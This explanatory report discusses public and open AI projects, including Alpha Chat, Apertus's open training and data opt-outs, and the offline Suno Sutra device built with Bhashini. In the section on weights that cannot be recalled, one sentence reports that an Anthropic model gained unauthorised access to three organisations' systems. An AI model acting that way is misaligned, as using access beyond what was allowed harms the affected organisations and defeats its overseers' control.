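Besides Alpha Chat and the companies' free chatbots, people can already use at least two services that present themselves as alternatives to Big Tech. The Public AI Inference Utility is a nonprofit website that offers models built by public institutions. The user-owned Inference Cooperative sells access to open models. All of these coexist with private AI, so that part of the definition doesn't distinguish them.

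| Test | Current AI's Alpha Chat | Public AI Inference Utility | Inference Cooperative | A company's free chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a government programme? | No, though governments support Current AI | No, though public institutions supply models and computing | No | No |
| What does a user pay? | Free use is the aim | Nothing for basic chat; paid tiers planned | From $5 a month | Nothing, up to a limit |
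| Who can use it? | Anyone, in principle; it is still a prototype | Anyone online | Anyone who can pay the dues | Anyone where the company offers it |
| Who can change the terms? | Current AI and its partners | The project's team | The members | The company |
| Do users have a vote? | None announced | None announced | Yes | No |

The Utility opened in September 2025, on the day the Swiss team released Apertus, and offered a free chat with the model. National supercomputing centres can train a model but aren't set up to answer the public's questions around the clock, and according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), the project exists to fill that gap. It added Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Current AI's Alpha Chat may be better designed, but it came ten months after the Utility's free chat.

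The Utility runs on donated computing, with advertising as another source of money. Public AI's listed partners include Australian, German and Singaporean public institutions, but also Intel and Amazon Web Services, so Big Tech is helping to power a service meant as an alternative to it. The project hopes governments will eventually contribute steadily. Under "public governance" it promises to be open about its funding, its choice of models and its principles. It also invites each country's users to decide together on the standing instructions that its chatbot follows. That is more participation than most chatbots offer, but openness about decisions doesn't by itself let users overturn them.

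Public AI's *About us* explains that the nonprofit Metagov sponsors the Utility. Metagov also created the Inference Cooperative, where users do have a vote. Members choose how much to pay, starting at $5 a month, and all get $15 of monthly credit and an equal say in running the service, including its prices. Many pay $15, which at best covers their own credit. If everyone used their full credit, the dues would fall short unless enough members paid more than $15. The cooperative already tells members that the sliding scale of dues will have to change as usage grows.

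A cooperative can work at a larger scale too. Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes one that would provide AI to universities at cost. The universities would elect a board, which would hire the managers. After readers' comments, Schneider added that students should have representatives on the board, since they would be using a service that their universities controlled. Every cooperative has some version of this problem, because it answers to its members, who are seldom the whole public. For example, a farmer in rural India who has no bank card doesn't get the service or a vote.

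None of the four is a public option in Sitaraman and Alstott's sense, because no government runs any of them. Current AI meets some of the other tests. It has a public purpose, aims to make its products free and open to anyone, and doesn't try to replace private AI. That is enough to fit Mozilla's account of public AI, and perhaps Tarkowski and Sieker's, if French money counts as public control. But Current AI doesn't meet the Public AI Network's test of permanence, because nobody is obliged to keep the service free or running.

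Current AI fails most clearly on control. Neither its launch announcement nor The Next Web's account of it mentions any vote for users or the wider public. The MacArthur Foundation listed "public oversight" among Current AI's aims, but as something its grants would bring to AI systems, not to Current AI itself. Alpha Chat gives users some control over their own sessions. EPFL says they can see the tools at work and delete all their data with a button. But users can't remove the people who decide how Alpha Chat develops.

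For now, Current AI looks more like what the legal scholar Jon Michaels calls a "private option". Sitaraman and Alstott summarize this as private bodies taking on a government's responsibilities, sometimes with their own democratic procedures. Current AI has taken on the responsibility and could still add democratic procedures, for example by letting users or grantees elect part of its board.

Until then, citizens can influence Current AI only through the governments that support it, and only if those governments have a say in its decisions. French voters have the strongest claim to influence, given how much their state has promised. Some of the first grants went to Kenya, Brazil and Lebanon, but of these three only Kenya is a partner country.

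## What counts as open: Alpha Chat and the Apertus model

Users of Alpha Chat have no vote on how Current AI runs it, but they may be able to run their own copy of the software, which nobody can do with ChatGPT. How useful this is depends on which parts are open and in what sense. Developers use "open" both for models that people can only download and for models whose entire construction they can retrace.

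### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers can send questions and receive answers, but they can't inspect the model or keep using it if the company withdraws it.

Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, publish the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model privately or train it further on new examples. The developers usually keep the training data secret. In their technical report on Apertus, EPFL and its partners complain that these developers often disclose little about the data beyond the number of tokens.

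A fully open model also comes with its training code and either the training data or the means to rebuild that data. Examples include Apertus and OLMo, a model from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

| Can an outsider... | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| run the model on their own computers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| train it further? | Only if the company offers this | Yes | Yes |
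| check whether a given text was in the training data? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| rebuild it from scratch? | No | No | Yes, with enough computing |
| keep it if the developer withdraws it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Downloadable models can also come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, bans certain uses and requires the very largest companies to ask permission.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, change it and share it. The developer has to release the weights, the code and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but can keep the data itself private.

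The allowance for private data caused a dispute. Suppose a hospital trains a model to read X-rays. It can publish the weights and the code, but privacy law stops it from publishing its patients' X-rays. The Initiative wanted such a model to qualify if the hospital described the X-rays thoroughly. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that people can't really study or change a model without its data. An outsider couldn't check the hospital's X-rays for wrong labels, or retrain the model without the mislabeled ones.

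The critics are right that a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself when someone is looking for mistakes, since the developer who wrote it may not know about them. But requiring developers to release the data would exclude the hospital's model, however useful it was. The Initiative's rule is also far stricter than the everyday use of "open", and Llama fails it because of both its licence and its undisclosed data.

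The argument mostly doesn't apply to Apertus, because the Swiss team drew its training data from collections anyone can download and published the code that filters and combines them.

### Bdeir's case for openness

Bdeir explained why she wants AI to be open in a podcast interview, which Graham published as *Open Source Is Mischief*. She gave three premises:

- Technology governs every part of life, so its makers should design it with everyone in mind. Openness is the best way to achieve this, because most people will never work for a large technology company.
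- AI exists because of open source. To take the gains of decades of shared work and close them off is wrong, and it abandons the method that produced the progress.
- Technology is imperfect. When an AI system used by the police, immigration officials or an army makes a mistake, people need to be able to examine it.

AI affects everyone, but that doesn't mean it must be open. Medicines affect nearly everyone too, and regulators require drug companies to test them on suitable patients but not to give away their patents. Openness also mainly helps people with the skills and computers to use it. Unlike regulation, though, it lets people whom every developer has overlooked act without persuading anyone. Speakers of a language that Apertus handles badly could train it further on their own texts, and EPFL and its partners chose a training schedule that makes this easier.

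Bdeir's history is largely right, and Apertus illustrates it. The Swiss team extended training software released by Nvidia, took its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) from the French company Mistral, and got most of its web text from collections prepared by Hugging Face. Her moral conclusion is less certain. Many of the people who shared their work chose licences that allow closed products, and the Swiss team has done the same, so a company could improve Apertus in secret and sell the result. A licence that required companies to share their improvements would prevent this, but would put off some of the businesses the team wants to attract. Closed models have also improved very quickly, which is some evidence against the idea that closing AI off holds it back, although their makers still rely on open tools.

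The argument from inspection is the most persuasive, and Bdeir illustrates it with a story. She once asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends each day's fast during Ramadan. The picture showed orange hummus, barely any food on the plates and no water, although guests at an iftar would have gone all day without drinking. She spent what felt like a whole day trying to find out which training images had led to it.

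An open-weight model would not have helped her much. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them where the orange hummus came from. She needed to search the training data, so her argument is for fully open models.

Even a fully open model reveals only part of what people would want to know. A police force that uses one to pick out suspects could still keep secret which photographs it searches, how close a match has to be and what officers do next. An inspector with legal powers could examine the whole system even if the model were closed, so openness matters most for journalists, researchers and others who have no such powers.

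Openness doesn't necessarily weaken large companies. On 24 July 2026, the day Apertus 1.5 came out, 25 companies and organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter calling for wider use of downloadable models. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that the letter's programme would spread AI further through the economy and public life without challenging corporate power. Nvidia stands to gain, since people who run their own copies of a model need chips to run them on. Current AI therefore can't treat openness as proof that the public is in charge, though this is no reason to prefer closed models.

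### Weights that nobody can recall

Bdeir's premises leave out the main safety objection, that nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. A company that finds its closed model helps users do something dangerous can change the model or switch it off for everybody at once, but if the Swiss team deleted Apertus from Hugging Face, every existing copy would still work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only a partial answer, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply.

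Supporters of openness usually reply that a model does little extra harm if it helps criminals no more than a search engine or other available models already do. Open models are also useful for defence. According to Artifacts' *Open it up*, several industry leaders responded to a security incident involving OpenAI by founding the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares open AI to protect computer systems. The newsletter also mentions that one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Keeping weights private evidently doesn't prevent accidents, although Anthropic could correct its model afterwards.

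The reply is convincing for Apertus because the leading companies' models are much more capable. It would be less convincing if a public alternative caught up with them, as many supporters want. They also value the permanence that worries the critics. A clinic that has downloaded Apertus can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with a foreign supplier.

The permanence of a release also affects people whose writing is in the training data. If a website's owner objects after a model is released, the developer can leave the site out of the next version, but copies of the old version won't change. The Swiss team therefore had good reason to deal with objections before training began.

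### How the Swiss team built Apertus

The two sizes of Apertus suit different users. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. The 8-billion-parameter version takes up about 16 gigabytes, and EPFL considers it the better choice for individuals.

EPFL and its partners count 1,811 languages in Apertus's 15 trillion tokens of training data, but the model may not be able to hold a conversation in all of them. The team kept smaller languages at roughly their share of the web, where text quickly becomes scarce outside the most common languages. The later training, which teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, used examples in 149 languages. Apertus was trained only on ordinary text in the other 1,600 or more.

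The team also changed the data mixture during training. It began with broad web text and some mathematics and computer code, then raised the quality of the text and the share of mathematics and code. The last stage added Wikipedia, texts with their translations and a small number of worked tasks. The order matters because the training software makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights in the final stage, and developers like to save their best material for it.

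#### Honouring opt-outs after the fact

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back many years. Website owners can ask automated visitors to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect these files at all normally use the version that was in force when the archive copied the page.

The Swiss team checked each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and removed everything the file blocked, including material from earlier years. Suppose a newspaper put its articles online in 2016 and blocked AI companies in 2024, once it realised what they were doing with them. The usual approach would keep the archived copies from 2016, because the newspaper's file didn't forbid their use at the time, but the team's filter would remove them. The team applied this filter to its web data from 2013 to 2024 and estimates that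 it lost 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

This is more considerate than the usual practice, but it has several gaps. The team checked the million English-language domains with the most text and the million largest in all other languages combined. A small site in a small language could easily fall outside that list, and then its objection would not count. Where the team found no file, it assumed that it could use the text. The team describes its data as "permissively-licensed", but most people who publish a web page have never granted a licence for it.

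The file also leaves the decision to whoever runs the website. The Next Web reported Bdeir's complaint that missionary translations of the Bible became training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. If a missionary organisation puts such a translation online and doesn't block AI developers, the Swiss filter will keep it. Developers can therefore respect every opt-out and still lack the consent that Current AI wants.

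The Swiss team also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and IP addresses in the web text with neutral markers. It removed the 5% of documents that its software rated most toxic in nine widely spoken languages, but did not filter text in the other 1,800 or so languages for toxicity.

#### Teaching the model to forget exact wording

A language model can memorise passages that appear repeatedly in its training data and may later reproduce them word for word. This is a problem for copyright and, if a passage contains somebody's personal details, for privacy.

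To prevent it, the Swiss team used a method called Goldfish loss. In normal training, the software penalises the model at every token according to how unlikely it thought that token was. With Goldfish loss, about one token in fifty doesn't count. The penalty for a stretch of text is

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given all the earlier tokens. Gᵢ is 0 if the software skips that token and 1 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped.

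Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so an identical passage has the same gaps each time it appears. The model could train on a page a hundred times without learning which tokens fill those gaps, so it has to guess them when reproducing the page. A 1,000-token passage has about 20 gaps. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time (an invented figure), it would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Skipping these tokens hardly affects its general command of the language, because it learns from the other 98% of tokens and encounters the skipped words elsewhere.

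EPFL and its partners tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data and repeating each between 1 and 128 times. They report that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. The method works less well on famous texts that exist online in many slightly different copies, because a changed word or comma moves the gaps, and the model can learn from one copy what is missing from another. It also doesn't stop the model from retelling a novel's plot in different words.

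### How good Apertus is

EPFL and its partners make two slightly different claims about the first version's results on multilingual tests, and the more cautious one is safer to repeat. In the technical report's summary, they write that Apertus "approaches" the best results among fully open models. In the introduction, they call the Apertus models the strongest open models on these tests at equivalent scale, and say they are ahead of open-weight models in several settings.

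The words "at equivalent scale" also narrow the comparison considerably. The team says the larger Apertus was the first fully open model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Sanders and Schneier point out that OLMo 3, the nearest comparable project, goes up to only 32 billion parameters. The large Apertus therefore has hardly any fully open rivals of its own size, and the comparison with open-weight models is a harder test. The range of languages is more impressive. The team tested cultural knowledge, factual knowledge and instruction following in 94 languages, including African languages that it believes no developer had considered before when training an open model.

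The Swiss team also compared its training method directly with that of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo. It trained models built the Apertus way on the data OLMo 2 had used at the start of its training, in the same order. At about 1 billion parameters, the Apertus design predicted the text as well as OLMo 2 after 46% fewer tokens, and at 7 billion it needed 30% fewer. These runs covered only the early part of training, so the reduction over a full run could be smaller. But anyone can use the method, and for a university with limited computing power, a reduction of that size might be more useful than the model.

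The team also reported what went wrong. It tried a less precise number format that made training about 26% faster, but after 300 billion tokens the model's predictions suddenly got much worse, and the team went back to an earlier copy. It also suspects that it set a main training parameter too low for the 70-billion model because it didn't have time to try more values. Other groups can now avoid both mistakes, a benefit of openness that benchmark scores don't measure.

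All these results are for the first version, so they don't measure how much version 1.5 improved on it. Later versions will depend on Swiss public support. Sanders and Schneier report that the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, received ten million graphics-chip hours a year on the Alps supercomputer. That equals about 1,140 chips running day and night. If the support stopped, another group could in principle carry on from the published weights and code, but it would need a similar amount of computing.

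### How Current AI assembled Alpha Chat

EPFL's article on Alpha Chat describes the aim of the 12-month AI Potluck project as a "vertically integrated" product. Companies use this term when they control every layer of a product so that the parts fit together well, as Apple does with its phones and their software. AI Potluck aims for the same fit with parts that different organisations control. The seven-week prototype tested whether that is possible.

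The Next Web reported that each of the ten organisations supplied a piece, such as a model, safety tools or computing power. It named only Hugging Face, Mozilla and MIT Media Lab, and didn't report what each of them supplied. Apertus, the Swiss model, is the only component whose maker is known. A full list of suppliers would be useful because a user who gets a harmful answer can't tell whether the fault lies with Apertus, another supplier's safety filter or the way Current AI combined them.

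Current AI chose Apertus after what EPFL calls an independent evaluation of open-weight models. EPFL doesn't name the evaluators and has an interest in the result. The evaluation looked at whether people could trace the training data to its origins, how open each model was, how its makers governed it, and how well it handled many languages. Apertus is strong on each of these. The listed criteria don't include general ability, such as solving a hard mathematical problem or writing a long program. Current AI was probably right to put its principles first for a project like this, but the choice doesn't show that Apertus gives the best answers.

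The seven-week schedule is in some tension with the Swiss team's own advice. The technical report warns that Apertus can invent facts and produce toxic or nonsensical text, and that developers should deploy it only after extensive adaptation and additional testing. Seven weeks is a short time for the partners to do that and build the rest of the chatbot. EPFL calls the result experimental, which is a fair warning to users.

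#### The path of a message

If the gardener who asked in Romansh about her tomato plant asks a follow-up question, the application sends the model that question, the earlier conversation and standing instructions on how to behave. All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. For Apertus, that is 65,536 tokens, or very roughly 48,000 English words.

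Romansh would probably fill the window sooner, because tokenizers tend to split less common languages into more pieces. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in another language, the second version takes about twice as much computation to process, and only half as much text in that language fits in the window. The Swiss team compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose Mistral's partly because its token counts were the most even across languages.

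Some chatbots can also use tools, such as a web search or a calculator, between the safety check on the question and the one on the answer. The model writes a request for a tool, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. Alpha Chat seems to work this way, since it has a view where users can watch the tools run.

The Next Web began its article with a farmer in India who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up. The first version of Apertus handles only text, so Alpha Chat would need another model to interpret her photograph.

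EPFL doesn't specify which size of Apertus the chatbot uses. The larger model needs nearly nine times as much calculation for each token, so the choice greatly affects what a free service would cost. The Swiss team released version 1.5 after Alpha Chat's launch, so the prototype presumably started on the older model. Switching would be easier because the same team made both versions, but the partners would have to retest the safety tools and standing instructions with the new one.

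#### A chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a person

According to EPFL, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible. It also shows them how much time and energy they have spent.

Companies that sell advertising or subscriptions have reason to want long and frequent visits, and a chatbot that seems like a friend may get more of them. Current AI doesn't need the revenue, so its chatbot can be plainer. But it may feel a milder version of the same pressure, because it is trying to raise another $2 billion and will want to show its funders that people use what it builds.

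The energy display could make people more aware of how much energy a question uses, but the figure can only be an estimate. A computer that serves many people at once doesn't measure each person's energy use separately, and the result depends on whether the calculation includes cooling, idle machines or a share of the energy used for training. The method would need to be published before anyone could compare Alpha Chat's figures with another chatbot's.

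Users also have to trust that the delete button erases their data. Open code would let a programmer check that the button is designed to erase everything, but not that the operator is running that exact code or has no backup. Users can be certain only if they run the chatbot on their own computers. Similarly, watching the tools at work can show that the chatbot searched for something, but not why the model then wrote what it did.

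AI Potluck has introduced version 0.2, titled *Make AI Yours*, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." A version number below 1 usually means that a product is unfinished. The slogan seems to promise users more control, but it could describe anything from a new settings page to a copy that people can run at home.

Alpha Chat has no known usage figures and no known independent tests of its answers, safety or languages. It also has no known public code repository, though one may exist. Missing usage figures are normal for an experimental chatbot a few months old. A public repository matters more, because without one nobody outside the project can check that the application is open source or run their own copy. The Swiss team, by contrast, published separate repositories for its data preparation, training and testing, along with the logs of its main training runs.

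### Is it open all the way down?

AI Potluck promises a product made "entirely" of open-source components. The answer varies from layer to layer.

| Layer | What Alpha Chat uses | Is it open? |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Software from Current AI and its partners | They present it as open source, but there is no known public repository |
| Safety tools | Not announced | Unknown |
| Model | Apertus | Yes, fully |
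| Training data | Mostly public web pages, plus code and reference works | Anyone can rebuild it, but most authors of the pages never granted a licence |
| Computing | Supplied by one or more of the ten organisations | Unknown |
| Chips | Not announced | Almost certainly not |

The safety tools could make the chatbot less open. Some popular safety filters are themselves language models, and Meta and Google have released theirs under licences that restrict their use. A chatbot with one of those filters would contain a component that doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, even though anyone could download the filter.

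Apertus was built with help from a few less open models. For example, the Swiss team graded the computer code in one of its datasets with a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which hasn't published the model's full training data. As a result, nobody can fully explain why some pieces of code got high marks and others didn't, though the grading didn't add any hidden text to Apertus. A strict reader could call this a flaw, but projects that refused all such help would have to grade millions of files some other way.

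The claim fails for hardware. The chips that run large models come from companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which don't let others copy their designs, and important parts of the software for Nvidia's chips are closed too. An open model does make it easier to change supplier. The Public AI Inference Utility, which also runs Apertus, started with graphics chips. According to Public AI's *Behind the scenes*, its engineers later set up the 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary Intel processors in Amazon's data centres, at lower cost. The utility's operators can therefore choose between several companies' chips, which gives them some bargaining power, but all of those chips are closed.

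AI Potluck could answer that "components" means software, and that people don't expect an open-source program to come with an open-source computer. Firefox, for example, is open source even on a Windows laptop. This is a reasonable defence of the chatbot, but it is harder to reconcile with Current AI's larger ambition. Bdeir describes the mission as an open stack "from hardware all the way to the applications", and she writes in *public interest ai*, a page on her website, that open infrastructure for AI hardware is becoming as critical as open data. So far, Current AI has shown that it can put together a chatbot around a fully open model, but the chatbot runs on chips as closed as everyone else's.

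## AI that runs without the internet: the Suno Sutra device

Suno Sutra, Current AI's other product, is a handheld device that runs its models locally, so it works without an internet connection. Alpha Chat needs a connection because its model runs in a data centre. Engineers from Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, built the Suno Sutra prototype in five or six weeks and showed it in New Delhi on 20 February 2026.

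### Local AI and cloud AI

Local AI, also called on-device or edge AI, does its calculations on the user's own device. With cloud AI, the user's phone sends each question to an operator's computers and displays the answer they return.

Local AI works where cloud AI can't, such as in a village without a mobile signal. It can also be more private, since recorded questions and the photographs that go with them can stay on the device. But some products run locally most of the time, not always. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, offers one that sends requests to its data centres in India when the device reaches its capacity. Suno Sutra did all its processing on the device when its makers demonstrated it.

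The owner of a local device pays for the computing in the purchase price and afterwards pays only for electricity, so Sarvam can advertise local models with no cost per query. Local AI isn't necessarily cheaper overall, though. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in February that its cloud service handled about 15 million requests a day on 200 graphics chips, or 75,000 per chip. A handheld device might answer twenty questions a day and sit idle the rest of the time, so a hundred villagers with a device each would own a hundred processors for work that one shared chip could probably do. Local devices appeal to Current AI because the buyer pays for the computing, so Current AI's bill wouldn't grow with the number of users the way it does with Alpha Chat.

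Local AI is harder to keep up to date. A cloud operator can correct a mistake once for everybody, while an offline device keeps the mistake until someone connects it or loads new files by hand. It also can't look up today's weather or market prices. Its makers learn less about how well it works, too. Nag described dashboards on which Bhashini's staff follow every request to the cloud service, including how long it takes and how customers use the system. An offline device sends them no data, which protects the user's privacy, but it could misunderstand speakers of one language for years before anyone at Bhashini noticed.

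The greatest loss is model size. The larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, and a handheld device has room for only a small fraction of that.

### Bhashini and the six-week build

Bhashini, a division of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, provides speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech. It aims to cover all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution, along with other languages and dialects, according to New Kerala's *BHASHINI AI Platform Advances India's Language Inclusion with AI-Powered Translation* (2026). Nag said in February that it covered 22 languages, plus another 14 in text only. Some hospitals already use it. Doctors at JIPMER, a medical institute, can dictate patients' histories and discharge instructions, according to Prokerala's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026).

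The programme began in 2023 with one employee in a one-room office. Many Indian languages had too little digital text to train a model on, so Bhashini sent out translators to create some. Large gaps remain, including 1.6 million place names that Nag said Bhashini still has to add. A speech recogniser is likely to get a village's name wrong if the name wasn't in its training data.

Bdeir said talks with Bhashini were under way when she arrived at Current AI in January, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). The engineers then had six weeks at most. Andrew Tergis led the work for Current AI, and Shailendra Pal Singh's team at Bhashini adapted its models to fit. They could move quickly because the main parts already existed. Bhashini had about 250 models, by Bdeir's count, and Nvidia sells small computers, called Jetson, for running AI. Current AI used the same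 method a few months later for Alpha Chat.

The result was a small black box with a microphone, a camera and a screen. Current AI & Kalpa Impact's *Making AI for everyone* (2026), the invitation to the demonstration, called it Current AI's "debut collaborative build". Kalpa Impact coordinated the project.

### One question, five steps

Tergis showed an application for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks about what is in front of the camera, and the device answers aloud in the same language. The same steps would work for the farmer in The Next Web's article, who wants to know what is wrong with her dying plant. She could, for example, photograph an aubergine plant and ask in Hindi why its leaves are wilting.

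| Step | What goes in | What comes out | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Her recorded voice | The question as Hindi text | Wind hides the word for "aubergine" |
| Translation | Hindi text | The question in English | A local name for a disease becomes an ordinary English word |
| Language model | The English question and the photograph | An answer in English | It names the wrong disease |
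| Translation | The English answer | The answer as Hindi text | It uses a technical term she doesn't know |
| Synthetic speech | Hindi text | A spoken answer | It mispronounces the name of a treatment |

Speech recognition software typically cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the pitches in each slice and predicts the text that best fits them. A translation model then takes the Hindi sentence and generates an English one token by token, much as a chatbot generates an answer.

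The language model in the middle has to use the photograph as well as the question. Such models usually have an extra part that divides a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The model processes these lists together with the question's tokens, so it can connect the word "leaves" with the brown patches in the picture.

A mistake at any step can spoil the answer. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each step is right 95% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely. The chance that all five are right is

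0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. A question in English doesn't need the two translations, and three steps give about 86%. On the same device, a Hindi speaker would therefore get a wrong answer 23% of the time and an English speaker 14% of the time.

In practice, mistakes affect one another. A strong accent can cause several words to be misheard at once, which makes the later steps less accurate. Sometimes a later step corrects the error, for example when the photograph shows which plant the farmer meant.

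Engineers can find faults in such a chain fairly easily because they can read the text that passes between the steps. The user has a harder time, because the synthetic voice sounds the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and a blind person can't compare the answer with the object on the table.

### Making the models small enough

All of these models have to fit in the device's memory. Quantisation makes this possible by storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits. The calculation is simple:

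memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and 2 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 makes them less precise, because a 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number can have only 16. In a common method, software divides the weights into blocks of perhaps 32 and chooses a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, the 16 possible values might run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.237 then becomes 0.2, which the file stores as the whole number 2, and the software multiplies it by 0.1 when the model runs. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so the file takes up about 2.25 gigabytes rather than 2.

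Quantised models also tend to run faster, which shortens the wait for a spoken answer. To produce each token, the processor normally has to read all the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the memory can deliver 100 gigabytes a second, the 8-gigabyte version can produce at most about 12 tokens a second, and the 2-gigabyte version about 50.

The Jetson inside Suno Sutra limits how capable its language model can be, but Tergis didn't specify during the demonstration which Jetson the device uses. *OpenClaw on Jetson*, Jetson AI Lab's guide to running an AI agent on these computers, recommends a model with 2 billion weights for a Jetson with 8 gigabytes of memory. Its example for the larger Jetsons has 30 billion.

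Singh told the audience that quantisation usually reduces accuracy, but that his team had reached a point where there was "no hit on the accuracy". He gave no figures. The claim could well be roughly true, since careful 4-bit versions of many models lose little on standard tests. To support it, Bhashini would have to run the original and quantised models on the same recordings and photographs and publish the error rates for each language, because an average over 22 languages could hide a serious loss in one of them. The language model works only in English, so this risk applies to the speech and translation models.

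Bhashini would also have to test the whole chain, because small losses at each step add up. In the example above, a drop from 95% to 94% at every step would lower the final figure from 77% to 73%.

Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech's grip on AI* reported Singh's claim as "no drop in accuracy" despite the limited hardware. Singh was talking about the effect of quantisation on Bhashini's models, but readers could easily take the claim as a comparison with cloud AI. A small model that loses no accuracy when compressed is still much less capable than the best models in data centres.

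### What the demonstration showed

The engineers asked the device three questions. The first, in Hindi, was about a photograph that Singh took on stage. Tergis then asked in English what was on the table, and the device correctly named Twix, Milky Way and KitKat wrappers. When he asked in Hindi which candy bar was the best in the world, it answered Twix, Rest of World reported.

The prototype could evidently recognise speech, interpret a picture and reply aloud without a connection, which is a good result for six weeks' work. But the answer that impressed people most, which included brand names, was a reply to English, so it didn't test the translation. The question about the best candy bar did test it, but that question asked for an opinion and had no wrong answer.

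The objects were also easy to identify, because the three wrappers carry their names in large Latin letters and pictures of them are common on the web. A strip of tablets with a small Tamil label would have been a harder test, and closer to what a blind person in India might need to identify. Three questions in a meeting room also can't show how often the device makes mistakes, how it handles the other 21 languages, or how long the battery lasts.

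### What gets lost in English

Sending every question through English lets one language model serve all 22 languages, which saves memory. Small models also usually perform best in English because most of their training text is in it. To add a language, Bhashini needs only speech and translation models for it.

Translating between Hindi and English loses some meaning. Hindi has three words for "you", ranging from intimate to respectful, while English has one. The translation model may therefore choose the wrong one when it translates an answer back into Hindi, which could offend an older user. Nag gave an example from Bengali, his first language, in which "everything is eaten", including water. When he started school and translated such phrases word for word, the other children laughed. A good translation model can handle common expressions like this one, but is less likely to correctly translate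 a village's name for a crop disease.

The first step also requires a written form of the language. Nag says Bhashini recently digitised Bhili, a tribal language with no script. To run Bhili through this chain, engineers would have to write it in another language's script and choose spellings for words that few people have ever written.

Translation also can't add knowledge that the language model lacks. At the New Delhi session, Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry, retold a scene from a film about tribal women in the state of Jharkhand who label pictures for an American company. One of them marks a worm as harmless because she knows from her own forest that it eats only dying leaves, and her manager tells her off. The scene can't show how common such errors are, but if a model learned from the manager's labels, the farmer would hear in perfect Hindi that she should kill a harmless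 worm. One expert interviewed by Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wants Indian AI to be more than "a translated version of someone else".

The alternative, a language model that works directly in the user's language, would cut the chain from five steps to three. The smaller Apertus has 8 billion weights and would need about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it might fit on a device like this one. But its first version can't read photographs, and the model would also have to be good enough in each of the 22 languages to make up for losing the advantages of English.

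### An Nvidia processor in an open device

"Open hardware" usually means hardware whose makers publish the circuit diagrams, parts list and case design so that others can build and change it. It can still contain closed chips, and the Jetson at the centre of Suno Sutra is a proprietary Nvidia product.

This is in tension with Bdeir's case for the device. She told the session that dependence on large companies begins with hardware, because start-ups write software for a company's device, as they did for the iPhone, and soon can't do without it. In *Why AI hardware needs to be open*, Bdeir objects to companies that develop such products in secret and deliver them sealed. A developer who tunes software for Nvidia's processor comes to depend on Nvidia in the same way.

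This dependence is milder, however, because Nvidia sells the Jetson as a general-purpose computer and the buyer can install any model that fits. Tergis said that the processing doesn't depend on it and that it "just happens to be the platform we've chosen at the moment". Running the same application at a similar speed on another company's processor would prove this. Open chips are further off. Shaastra reports that a team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras developed Shakti, an open-source family of processors, but these are general processors and couldn't simply replace a Jetson.

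The models might not all be open either. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Bhashini's platform as a combination of open and proprietary models, and the engineers didn't say on stage which kind they had put on the device. If some are proprietary, developers may be able to replace them with open ones. In September 2026, Bodhan AI, a centre at the same institute, worked with partners including Nvidia to release open models for speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech in Indian languages, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026).

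In February, Current AI and Bhashini planned to publish the device's complete designs and instructions on GitHub, a website where developers share code. By July, The Next Web described the device as already "open-sourced". There is no known public repository, though one may exist. Until people can find the files, only those who receive a device from the organisers can build on it.

### The innovation challenge

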